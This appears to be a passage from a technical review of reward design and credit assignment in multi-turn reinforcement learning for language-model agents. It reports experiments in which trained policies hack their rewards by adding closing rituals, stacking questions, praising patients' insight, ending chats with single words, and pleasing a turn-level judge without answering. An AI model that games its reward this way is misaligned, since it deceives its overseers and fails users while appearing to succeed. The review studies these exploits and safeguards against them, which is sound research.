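A graded score with equal weight on every turn is still one value for the whole dialogue, so it is a sparse reward, although Zhou and colleagues call all the graded versions dense. The best result in the table therefore came from a more informative sparse reward, and splitting that reward across turns led to worse results.

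Graded scoring helps because the training algorithm, GRPO, learns only from differences in score between attempts at the same task. If all six attempts fail, pass-or-fail scoring gives them the same score and the model learns nothing from them. On average, 65 per cent of the groups of attempts had usable differences under pass-or-fail scoring, compared with 90 per cent under graded scoring. Using just three score levels produced nearly all of the gain.

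The averages come from five runs, except those for random placement, which come from four. Graded scoring beat pass-or-fail scoring by 0.079, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.009 to 0.149. Placing credit on turns that made progress did worse than spreading it evenly in all five runs. In the four runs that also tested random placement, placing credit on random turns scored 0.014 higher than placing it on progress turns, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.10. That interval is too wide to show that the two methods are equal, but there is no sign that placing credit on progress turns helped.

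These effects are small, and the test is noisy. When Zhou and colleagues retested the same four trained models, the scores changed by between −0.04 and +0.16. They therefore compared rewards only within the same test session, which removes shifts that affect every model but not random variation between individual conversations. The claim that pass-or-fail training harms the model is also weakly supported, since the drop isn't statistically significant in an ordinary paired test on the five runs.

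The finding about placement has firmer support from BFCL, a benchmark of tool use with scripted user messages. Placing credit on visible progress lowered success by 3.6 percentage points across eight runs, and random placement lowered it by 3.4.

### Why correct placement did no better than random

The placement was correct only in a narrow sense. In 98 per cent of the retail conversations, all the measured progress fell on the one turn when the agent changed the database. But a successful product exchange takes five to eight tool calls, since the agent first has to find the customer, the order and the replacement product. Those lookups don't change any records, so they get no credit, for much the same reason that a clarifying question can get less credit than the answer it made possible.

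Giving the credit to a random turn is no worse than giving it to the turn where progress becomes visible, because either way most of the necessary steps get none. So the result shows that the point where progress becomes visible is a poor guide to each turn's true contribution. It doesn't show that knowing the true contribution would be useless.

The even version also gave out more credit in total, because every turn received the full weight, although a cap on update size kept the updates comparable. A later experiment on BFCL, using a tool-using model from the Llama 3.1 family and 20 runs, compared versions with the same total credit. Putting the credit on one turn lowered the score by 4.8 points compared with spreading it over all turns. Putting it on about three steps lowered the score by 1.7 points, and spreading it over all the tool calls caused no measurable drop. Giving every turn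 the full weight added another 3.3 points, so the total amount of credit matters too.

In all the placed versions, a turn was reinforced only by its own share, which is one-turn training. The invariance argument predicts that adding later rewards will repair much of the damage, because a lookup then gets credit for the database change that follows it. Zhou and colleagues tried this with an 8-billion-parameter model on BFCL. The version that counted later progress scored 4.5 points higher (interval 0.3 to 8.7) than the one that rewarded only steps with visible progress, and about as well as even credit. This result supports the prediction directly, but the evidence is modest because it comes from five runs.

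In an artificial task where each step counted only if all the earlier ones were right, assigning credit to specific steps worked better than spreading it evenly once the checker could judge about 80 per cent of the necessary steps. Checkers can judge about 15 per cent of those steps in the retail tasks and 40 per cent in BFCL. The 80 per cent threshold has not been confirmed on real models. When the researchers supplied labels for the correct lookups, targeted credit still did no better than even credit.

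All the comparisons on real models stop after the first round of training, so they show which way a reward first pushes a policy but can't show an exploit that develops later, like the one in the web shop.

### When a turn signal brings new evidence

A customer's next message gives evidence about individual turns, which splitting an outcome does not. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* uses this evidence by having a simulated customer attach a hidden label to each message, such as "confirm" or "challenge". A confirmation, a requested detail or the end of the conversation gives +1 to everything the agent has done since the customer last spoke. A challenge, a request for clarification or a change of mind gives −1. Training compares these values across attempts and adds them to the checked outcome.

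This raised average success on nine sets of tasks, compared with the matched outcome-only control, from 34.7 to 40.6 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.5 to 52.7 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter one, over three runs per model. Placement did matter here. In a single-run test with the smaller model, moving each reaction back or forward by one exchange, or randomising its sign, removed the gain.

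Most of the improvement came from two sets of telecom tasks, in which customers have to carry out steps on their own phones. Without those tasks, the larger model's average rises only from 43.7 to 44.0 and the smaller one's from 35.9 to 38.6. A customer's reaction may be unusually informative when the agent has to talk the customer through a repair, and may be less informative about whether an agent picked the right product. The agent also gets +1 when a customer closes the conversation, whether or not the problem is solved, and only the checked outcome can correct for this.

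Search tasks also have checkable outcomes, since a program can compare the agent's answer with a known one. In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge each turn and gave the final answer its own reward. When they trained the agent using PPO on full conversations, it got 44.7 per cent of answers correct with both rewards and 43.2 per cent with the outcome reward alone.

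The same researchers also split conversations into individual turns and trained on each turn separately. Accuracy with turn rewards was only 29.3 per cent, even though the turns often earned high rewards. Splitting the conversations caused part of the loss, because accuracy with outcome-only training also fell, to 33.5 per cent. Still, high turn rewards alongside poor answers are what one would expect from a policy that satisfies the judge at each turn but no longer works towards answering the question.

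The source of the evidence for progress also matters. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) compared three measures of partial progress on web tasks. Progress that a program verified in the site's underlying data tracked final success better than either visible activity, such as clicks, or a language model's assessment of the screen. *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026) rewarded each turn by how much it improved the answer, measured against a reference. Removing those rewards lowered scores by about 4 per cent on simple questions and 15 per cent on questions that needed several searches.

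### A 14-point gap with too many causes

*Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* is weaker evidence against dense rewards than it first appears. On airline tasks, a 30-billion-parameter model solved 58 per cent before training, 68 per cent after training on the outcome and 54 per cent after training with dense turn rewards. The researchers attribute most of the gap between the two training runs to the learning rate, which was a third as high in the dense run.

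The dense run also lasted 187 updates, against 60 for the sparse run. Another sparse run, with ordinary GRPO and 480 updates, ended at 54 per cent, the same as the dense run. Changing the sparse recipe therefore made as much difference as switching to dense rewards. With a smaller model, sparse training got markedly worse after about 70 updates, so the 60-update run might have ended lower with more training. The paper reports one result per setting, and none of its listed runs changes only the learning rate.

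The turn rewards came from comparing the agent's tool calls with a list of correct ones. An exact match earned 1, a lookup 0.3 and an unlisted change to the database 0.1. Training scored each turn and the whole conversation relative to other attempts, then added the two scores. In failed conversations, a lookup got about +0.05 for itself and about −0.87 for the outcome, so training discouraged lookups, which the designers had meant to encourage. The researchers call this a misaligned advantage.

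Sparse training gives every turn in a failed conversation a negative weight, and successful conversations have the opposite effect, so a negative weight in a failed conversation isn't necessarily a fault. The paper's abstract attributes the whole 14-point loss to misalignment, but in the paper's own breakdown misalignment accounts for only 5 per cent of it, or 0.7 points.

To calibrate the rewards, the researchers replaced the designers' guesses with values based on how strongly each kind of action correlated with success, then checked that the final weights worked in the intended direction. Lookups were as common in failed conversations as in successful ones, so their reward dropped to zero. The reward for unlisted database changes went from +0.1 to −0.1. The researchers also gave the outcome less weight and fixed errors in how tool calls were matched.

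The calibrated version reached 69.5 per cent, 1.5 points above the sparse run, or three conversations out of 200. Calibration seems to have repaired a bad dense reward, but a difference this small doesn't show that a good dense reward beats rewarding the outcome alone.

Calibrating a chatbot this way would also be risky. In the earlier support-team example, clarifying questions helped but correlated with lower ratings, so a reward based on that correlation would penalise them.

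### The training algorithm changes the answer

Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, varied how often text-adventure games gave rewards. These games have no user, but each has a definite goal. A 7-billion-parameter model won 29 per cent of them before training.

| Average steps per reward | Games won with PPO | Games won with RLOO |
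|---|---|---|
| 10.2 (sparse) | 41% | 35% |
| 2.9 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.2 (densest) | 58% | 55% |

Intermediate rewards helped RLOO, and their exact frequency made no difference. PPO did best with the densest rewards but gained nothing from training at the middle setting. This may be because a new reward schedule changes what PPO's separate prediction model has to learn. Wang and Ammanabrolu suggest that RLOO's estimates are less sensitive to how often rewards arrive, but they don't test either explanation.

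Each figure comes from 100 test games, giving a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and the study reports no repeated training runs, so the drop from 41 to 29 per cent could be partly luck. The table is better evidence that a result from one algorithm may not hold for another than that any particular reward frequency works best.

On programming tasks in the same study, a pass-or-fail reward left the model's score at about 4 per cent, where it had started, while a reward for the share of tests passed raised it to 22 per cent. The evaluation also measured the share of tests passed, which gave the second reward an advantage. But the comparison supports the finding from the retail tasks that partial credit helps when full success is rare.

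*CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge tool-using conversations against a checklist, then assigned credit by conversation, by turn or by single step. Finer credit sped up learning at first but led to earlier, more severe collapses, while credit for the whole conversation kept working. The judge's reward fell during the collapses, so training had broken down rather than produced reward hacking. The researchers think that finer credit let more of the judge's random errors into the updates, and that normalisation then amplified them.

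### When few turns matter

Pernot and Retault argue that turn-level credit should help most when decision density, the share of turns that affect the outcome, is low, because sparse training then picks up noise from many routine turns. They also work out what happens when the turn-level weights contain errors.

With $\rho$ for decision density and $\sigma^2$ for the noise per turn that those errors add to the update, the advantage in signal-to-noise ratio is

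$$\frac{\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{turn}}}{\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{sparse}}}\propto\frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho+\sigma^2}}$$

If one turn in 25 matters, exact weights give a fivefold advantage, and an error of $\sigma^2 = 0.12$ halves it. Once the error is much larger than the fraction of turns that matter, lowering that fraction brings almost no further benefit.

The formula covers only errors that average to zero in the update, so it doesn't apply to a reward model that overrates every warm farewell. That bias adds reward to routine turns, which turn-level credit was supposed to keep from influencing the update.

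Pernot and Retault tested the theory in a small artificial maze where only some door choices affected success. When one turn in 51 mattered, exact weights improved the signal-to-noise ratio 17-fold. In training with estimated weights, the turn-level method needed about half as many updates as the sparse one. When every turn mattered, the two needed the same number. Nobody has yet measured what fraction of turns matter for real language-model agents, so the size of the benefit there is unknown.

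The theory can be reconciled with the retail results, where concentrating credit did harm, because it doesn't count every necessary turn as important. If an agent always looks up the order, the lookup is necessary, but the agent has nothing left to learn there. The retail model completed the whole chain of tool calls in only about 70 per cent of conversations, so its lookups still needed reinforcement, which credit on the final database change didn't provide. Concentrated credit can help only if the agent has few decisions left to learn and the credit goes to those decisions.

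Sometimes neither the grading nor the placement of rewards makes a difference. A 4-billion-parameter model finished the retail chain in 24 per cent of conversations, and Zhou and colleagues found no difference in results between its rewards, probably because there were too few successes to reinforce. At the other extreme, a capable policy can learn well from a single score in a short conversation where nearly every turn matters, as long as its attempts don't all get the same score.

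Placing reward on the right turns can help more in a long support chat where one clarifying question is decisive. Dividing the rating badly among turns can also do the most damage there, because a single final rating gives little evidence of which turn was decisive, and many courteous turns could receive the credit instead.

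## Which safeguards keep the benefit and remove the exploits?

Most safeguards against exploited turn rewards address only one of the three invariance conditions, that turn rewards add up to the true score. They do little when a policy is trained on one turn at a time. Several also need a score for every new dialogue, which many developers don't have.

### Rescaling to the true score

If a new dialogue has a true score, a developer can multiply all its turn rewards by the same factor so that they add up to that score. In the earlier example of the ambiguous question, the hasty dialogue with two closings had turn rewards totalling 1.0 but a true score of 0.6, so the factor is 0.6. The developer can instead subtract the surplus from the last turn's reward, as RUDDER's correction does.

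| Dialogue | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Question, −0.1 | Answer, +0.6 | Closing, +0.4 | 0.9 |
| Hasty, two closings | Guess, +0.2 | Closing, +0.4 | Closing, +0.4 | 1.0 |
| The same, rescaled | Guess, +0.12 | Closing, +0.24 | Closing, +0.24 | 0.6 |
| The same, corrected at the end | Guess, +0.2 | Closing, +0.4 | Closing, 0 | 0.6 |

With either correction, whole-dialogue training favours the careful dialogue, 0.9 to 0.6. In one-turn training, the guess still earns more than the question (+0.12 after rescaling, against −0.1).

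Rescaling also makes earlier rewards depend on later messages. Adding a second closing to the hasty dialogue lowers the guess's reward from 0.2 to 0.12 and raises the total reward for closings from 0.4 to 0.48. Whole-dialogue training therefore slightly favours a first closing that invites a second, although the true score is 0.6 either way. Subtracting the surplus at the end avoids this, because the second closing then earns nothing.

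Multiplying the turn rewards to match the true score can reverse their signs if the inferred total is negative. For example, a total of −0.1 and a true score of 0.6 give a factor of −6, which reverses the sign of every turn reward. Norm-ITPO avoids this because its exponential shares are always positive.

A developer who has true scores for new dialogues could also train on those scores directly. Training on whole dialogues with the correction added at the end gives the same average update as sparse training, so the only remaining benefit is less noise. A developer with a fixed set of rated dialogues could rescale the turn rewards to match a score predicted by a model that reads the whole conversation. Extra closings would then no longer raise the reward just by adding terms to a sum, but the policy could still learn to exploit the predictor.

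### Refitting the reward model on new dialogues

A reward model fitted only once becomes less reliable as the policy's dialogues move away from those the model was fitted to. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes PRIME, a loop that refits the reward model throughout training. The policy and the reward model start as copies of the same language model. In each round, the policy writes four solutions to each problem in a batch of mathematics and programming problems, and a program checks the answers or runs tests. PRIME uses the results to refit the reward model, so that its total reward for a solution predicts whether the solution is correct. It also uses them, together with the implicit rewards for individual tokens, to update the policy.

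After 240 training steps, the policy trained with PRIME averaged 41.0 per cent on seven benchmarks, compared with 36.9 per cent for training on outcomes alone and 28.8 per cent before either kind of training. Refitting the reward model made each step about 28 per cent slower, but PRIME needed 40 per cent as many steps to reach the same training reward, so it was about twice as fast overall.

Cui and colleagues also compared freezing a reward model with continuing to refit it, after first training it on 500,000 additional examples. The frozen model was highly accurate at first at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, but became steadily worse as the policy changed. With refitting, the model's accuracy rose, and the policy did better too. Refitting therefore helps keep the totals right for the solutions the policy currently writes, but it does not check how the reward model divides a total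 among the steps.

Implicit rewards may need refitting more than other kinds of reward. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) cites evidence that they can generalise worse than ordinary reward models when the data change, possibly because they rely more on superficial wording.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the loop to whole turns in a method called iStar. The policy attempts each task eight times, and iStar sorts the attempts into better and worse by outcome. It then refits the reward model so that better attempts get higher totals. The reward for a turn is the same scaled log-ratio as in ITPO, except that the most recent copy of the policy replaces the fixed reference model. A message earns a positive reward only if the reward model assigns it a higher probability than the policy does. If farewells get too much credit,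 their reward should therefore shrink as the policy learns to send them, unless the next refit raises their probability under the reward model again.

In the simulated web shop, iStar raised the success rate from 77.4 per cent with outcome rewards alone to 86.5 per cent, averaged over three runs. Its test on SOTOPIA includes the sparse baseline that Sotopia-RL's study lacks. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the goal score on hard scenarios rose from 7.92 to 8.06 when the model talked to itself, and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. The paper reports these gains as 14 and 48 per cent, but they are 0.14 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale, or about 2 and 7 per cent.

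A program scored the purchases in the web shop, while in SOTOPIA a language model judged the conversations for both training and testing. If such a judge overrates tidy final summaries, the reward model will overrate them too after refitting. The sum condition then holds for the judge's score but not for what the user gained, and refitting more often only makes the reward model match the judge more closely.

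Refitting the reward model has limits even when the new labels are right. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a small model to write single replies, using a much larger reward model in place of human judgment. In each of four rounds, they collected new preferences between the latest policy's replies, refitted a small reward model and trained the policy again. In the first round, the policies that drifted furthest from the starting model ended with negative true scores. In later rounds, policies trained with refitted reward models kept positive scores at the same distance. The gains faded after three rounds, and some exploitation remained after the fourth.

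The best method kept the preferences from every round and restarted the policy from the original model each round. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier exploitation, and their average true score was no higher than zero in the last two rounds. A better reward model does not by itself undo what a policy learned from a worse one, so a developer who finds an exploit late may have to return to an earlier copy of the policy.

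### Penalties discovered during training

Penalties can correct a reward model without any new human ratings. The method of Baldo and colleagues, called Dynalize, has one language model look for exploits while the policy trains and another penalise them. The reward for a reply $y$ to a conversation $x$ is

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{RM}}(x,y)-\lambda\sum_{j\in B}h_j(x,y)$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $B$ is the current list of penalties, and $h_j$ is 1 if the reply shows behaviour $j$ and 0 otherwise. Each behaviour costs $\lambda=0.5$.

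Every five updates, a large model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent replies and their scores and looks for flaws in the replies that scored above average for their conversation. It can propose a penalty for a flaw only if it finds examples in at least two conversations. A second check rejects proposals that overlap with existing penalties. A smaller model then judges every new reply against the list of penalties. A penalty is dropped from the list once none of the sampled replies triggers it.

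In the main experiment, Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write a counsellor's next reply in stored conversations with patients. The reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences between replies. They evaluated the policy with MindEval, in which it talks to 50 simulated patients for ten turns each and a language model rates the conversations from 1 to 6.

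| Training | MindEval, best checkpoint | MindEval, near the end | Reward model's score, near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |

The policy trained without penalties kept gaining reward, but its MindEval score peaked and then declined. By the end of training, more than 90 per cent of its replies showed at least one of the 20 behaviours that Dynalize had found, and the average reply showed more than four. About 60 per cent began with "Okay", up from almost none. When one patient wrote that irritation "kinda took over", this policy recapped the patient's week at length and offered three exercises, while the policy trained with penalties asked what the moment had been like.

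GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played the patients and judged the conversations, so MindEval was not an independent measure here. Baldo and colleagues had two other models judge the same conversations. Near the end, the lead was 0.45 points under GLM 5.2 and 0.46 and 0.64 under the other two, so a quirk of one judge is unlikely to explain it. But all the judges were language models, and each figure comes from one training run.

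#### The multi-turn run

In the main experiment, the policy never had to continue a conversation it had spoiled, so Baldo and colleagues also let it write up to four replies to a simulated patient. The reward model scored each reply in the context of the conversation so far. The reward for the conversation was the average of those scores, and every reply received the same weight in training.

Averaging the turn scores instead of summing them removes the simplest reason to stretch a conversation, but it doesn't correct the individual scores. In the example of the ambiguous question, the careful and hasty dialogues both average 0.30 per turn, and adding a second closing raises the hasty one to 0.33.

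The policy again exploited the reward. The MindEval score rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, and adding penalties prevented the fall. As in single-turn training, the policy asked several questions in one reply and offered lists of options. Dynalize also flagged exaggerated praise of patients' insight and closing rituals, such as asking whether there was anything else to cover.

A chatbot was rewarded for closing rituals, which resemble the predicted exploit of adding farewells. But its reward came from preferences between single replies, so the run doesn't show that splitting a conversation's rating across its turns would produce the same habit. The list of penalties also doesn't include how common the closing rituals were.

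The multi-turn penalties can also be exploited, because a conversation loses points only once for each kind of behaviour, however many replies show it. A policy that stacks questions in its first reply can therefore do so in the next three without losing more points.

#### When one exploit replaces another

Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the reward model itself. They added about 15,000 pairs to its 30,000 training examples, each matching a high-scoring reply that triggered no penalty with a reply that triggered at least one. Accuracy on test preferences hardly changed, from 78.5 to 78.6 per cent. A new policy trained on the repaired reward model still peaked and then declined on MindEval.

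Most of the exploits were new. In one, the policy ended conversations with a single word or fragment such as "Night.", similar to the "Thank you." that mathematics models learned to send. Stacked questions also returned, although the new training data had targeted them.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a similar shift in an experiment with three families of exploit. When training blocked two of them, the model concentrated on the one that still earned reward. Training on a correct reward suppressed the exploits, but they came back quickly when the faulty reward returned. Their quick return is a reason to be careful about retiring penalties. In Dynalize's creative-writing run, the penalty for excessive length was added to the list at update 25 and had to be added again at update 45.

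Penalties bring the totals closer to the true score only for exploits that a person or model has already noticed. Dynalize reacts only after a behaviour has appeared in several replies, and judging every reply adds computation. The judge also has no access to what happens after a reply, so it can penalise a reply for containing two questions even if the patient's answers to both turn out to be essential. For clarifying questions, a developer would need to check that a penalty doesn't create the opposite error of scoring useful questions too low.

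### Turn and dialogue rewards on separate scales

When each new dialogue has a score, training can use it together with the turn rewards. A simple sum works badly if one kind of reward varies much more than the other, because the larger differences then dominate the update. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, address this in a method for sales agents called DuCA. It calculates a weight for each turn from the turn rewards and another from the dialogue's outcome, standardises each kind across a batch, and adds them:

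$$A_t=w_{\text{turn}}\,\frac{A_t^{\text{turn}}-\mu_{\text{turn}}}{\sigma_{\text{turn}}}+w_{\text{dialogue}}\,\frac{A_t^{\text{dialogue}}-\mu_{\text{dialogue}}}{\sigma_{\text{dialogue}}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each kind of weight, and both $w$ factors were 1.

DuCA sets turn rewards by written rules instead of dividing a whole-dialogue score among the turns. A message earns up to 1 point for being close to 30 tokens long, and loses 2 points if it is too repetitive and copies the sales script too closely. The outcome reward combines a language model's judgement of whether the customer intends to buy with a deduction for forbidden claims. The turn rewards can't directly overrate warmth or agreement, but a 30-token farewell earns the full point for length whether or not it helps.

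The researchers fine-tuned a simulated customer on 10,000 samples of real sales conversations and trained the agent against it. The table compares DuCA with an imitation-trained model, GRPO, and two versions of DuCA that each lack one component.

| Training | Purchases | Compliance (0–100) | Turns | Repetition between turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 22.2% | 59.1 | 11.4 | 35.9% |
| GRPO | 22.9% | 65.4 | 12.5 | 15.3% |
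| DuCA | 24.4% | 66.7 | 9.9 | 2.7% |
| DuCA without separate scales | 24.1% | 64.1 | 10.3 | 1.7% |
| DuCA trained on single turns | 21.6% | 60.1 | 12.0 | 41.8% |

Yang and colleagues report that purchases rose 1.6 percentage points over GRPO, a relative gain of 6.8 per cent. Separate scales account for only 0.3 of those points, and the version without them was slightly less repetitive. Training on whole conversations mattered far more. The single-turn version led to fewer purchases than the imitation model and was more repetitive.

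Purchases in the simulator correlated with real ones at 0.97 across 50 combinations of products and customer types. This shows that the simulator predicts which products are easy to sell, but not that an agent trained to persuade simulated customers will also sell more to real ones.

iStar also combines turn and dialogue rewards on separate scales, and in the web shop the effect was larger. Success was 76.6 per cent with outcomes alone, 81.3 when Liu and colleagues added the turn rewards to the outcome first, and 89.1 with separate scales. However, these are single runs, and the result was sensitive to how much the turn rewards counted. Halving their weight lowered success to 79.7 per cent, and doubling it lowered success to 78.1.

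The careful and hasty dialogues show why the weight matters. Suppose training compares just these two, with one closing in each, and reinforces each turn by its own reward plus the dialogue's score. The question then gets −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8, and the guess gets the same total, 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. If the turn rewards and dialogue scores are standardised separately, the dialogue scores become +1 and −1, and the turn rewards become −1.69 for the question and −0.42 for the guess. The question then comes out ahead, with a total of −0.69 against −1.42. But if the turn rewards count more than about 1.6 times as much as the dialogue scores, the guess comes out ahead.

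Separate scales keep the true score influential enough to outweigh some errors in the turn rewards, but they don't restore an invariance condition. They can also do harm when the turn rewards hold little information, because standardising enlarges the errors, as may have happened with GELI.

Developers who can't afford to score every dialogue could score some of them. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) follows Cheng and colleagues in combining minimum-form credit with checked answers for 10 per cent of the mathematics problems. Without enough checked answers, the policies in some of its runs with a conventional step-level reward model exploited that model too quickly for the researchers to evaluate those runs. RSPO is stricter, since its final policy learns only from true outcomes.

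### Limits on drift and early stopping

A penalty for drifting from the starting model needs no new scores, but it can't tell a good change from an exploit. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, writes out how such a penalty changes the choice between two outputs. For two messages $a$ and $b$ in the same context, the best policy under the penalty satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi^*(b\mid s)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(b\mid s)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(s,a)-r(s,b)}{\lambda}\right)$$

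In the earlier example, one-turn training with $\lambda=0.1$ raised the share of guesses from 50 to 95 per cent. Raising $\lambda$ to 1 reduces this to 57 per cent. No value of $\lambda$ brings the share below 50 per cent, because a larger penalty shrinks the effect of the error without changing its direction. It also shrinks the effect of correct rewards by the same factor.

A KL penalty can substantially reduce task success. When Liu and colleagues added one to iStar in the web shop, success fell from 89.1 to 82.8 per cent in a single run. The penalty also does not reliably prevent exploitation. The counselling model of Baldo and colleagues learned its exploits even though the training loss contained a KL term.

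Other ways of measuring drift can help with rare exploits. According to *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), a paper on robot control, Huang and colleagues showed that a chi-squared divergence penalty gives guarantees that a KL penalty can't. The two penalties differ most on messages the starting model almost never sends. If the policy goes from sending a message once in 1,000 times to always sending it, the KL divergence is only 6.9, while the chi-squared divergence is 999. But if it goes from ending half its conversations with a farewell to ending all of them that way, the values are 0.69 and 1. Neither penalty does much to stop an exploit that was already common in ordinary conversation.

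The path a policy takes during training also seems to matter. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests periodically replacing the reference model with the current policy. In theory, several such stages have the same best policy as one stage with a weaker penalty. In the experiments, the reward model's scores were similar, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. A developer therefore can't tell how much quality a policy has lost from either the reward model's score or the strength of the penalty alone.

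With early stopping, developers don't have to choose a penalty, but they need a signal for when to stop. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that true quality can start to decline before the training reward levels off. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the reward from a model fitted to 10,000 runs kept rising even on validation tasks, while the success rate peaked and then fell, so waiting for the reward to level off would have meant stopping too late.

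Stopping early can recover much of the loss if the signal is better. In the counselling experiment, stopping at the best MindEval checkpoint would have given a MindEval score of 3.69 instead of 3.39, closing two thirds of the gap to the policy trained with penalties. This slightly overstates the benefit of early stopping, because MindEval was used both to pick the checkpoint and to score it. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stopped training when a detector flagged reward hacking, and GPT-4 preferred the resulting models to those trained with a KL penalty.

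Stopping early helps when the reward is a good guide at first and becomes a bad one later, as in the counselling runs, but not when an error in the reward pushes the policy the wrong way from the start. If one-turn training favours the guess over the question at the first update, not training at all is better than stopping early. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, says more generally that weaker optimisation does not repair an unreliable reward, and recommends combining limits on drift with changes to the reward.

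### What to count during training

Most of these exploits change the model's behavior in ways that are easy to count. Before training, a team can run the starting model on a fixed set of opening requests and record how long its dialogues are and how often it sends closing messages, asks questions and agrees with the user. Repeating the count at every saved checkpoint takes only a few hundred conversations and a script or language model to label the messages.

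| Count | Pattern that calls for a closer look |
|---|---|
| Closings, thanks and summaries per dialogue | They increase, or appear before the user has confirmed that the problem is solved |
| Questions per dialogue and per message | They increase as much for clear requests as for ambiguous ones, or fall for ambiguous ones |
| Agreement with the user's claims | It increases for false claims as well as true ones |
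| Turns and words per dialogue | They grow or shrink while task success stays the same |

A change in one of these counts doesn't prove that the policy has found an exploit. A policy that asks twice as many questions may have learned when it needs information, and shorter dialogues may mean faster help. Splitting the counts by type of request, as in the table, removes some of this ambiguity. So does adding a second farewell to a few hundred stored dialogues and scoring them again. If their total reward rises by more than users' ratings could justify, the team has found an exploit before the policy learns to use it.

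We need an independent measure to resolve the rest. For a support chatbot, this could be whether the export worked, whether the customer came back with the same problem, or ratings from people who don't know which policy they are talking to. *Reward Under Attack* similarly plots the average step reward and the share of correct answers during training in mathematics. If the chatbot's reward and the independent measure both rise, the extra questions are probably useful. If the reward rises while the independent measure stays flat or falls, the counts help show which habit is earning the reward.

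Small samples can hide a decline in task success. With 400 conversations at each of two checkpoints, a rise in closings from 50 to 60 per cent of conversations is almost three times its standard error, so the team would probably notice it. For a drop in task success from 60 to 55 per cent to reach twice its standard error, the team needs about 770 conversations per checkpoint. Exploits will therefore often show up in the counts before the harm is clear in the success rate. A sharp change in a count is a good reason to collect more outcomes.

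Choosing the checkpoint that scores best on the independent measure makes its score slightly too optimistic. If 20 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 60 per cent, and the team tests each on 400 new conversations, the best one will look about 4.6 points better than it is. Testing the chosen checkpoint again, on conversations that weren't used to choose it, gives an estimate without this bias.
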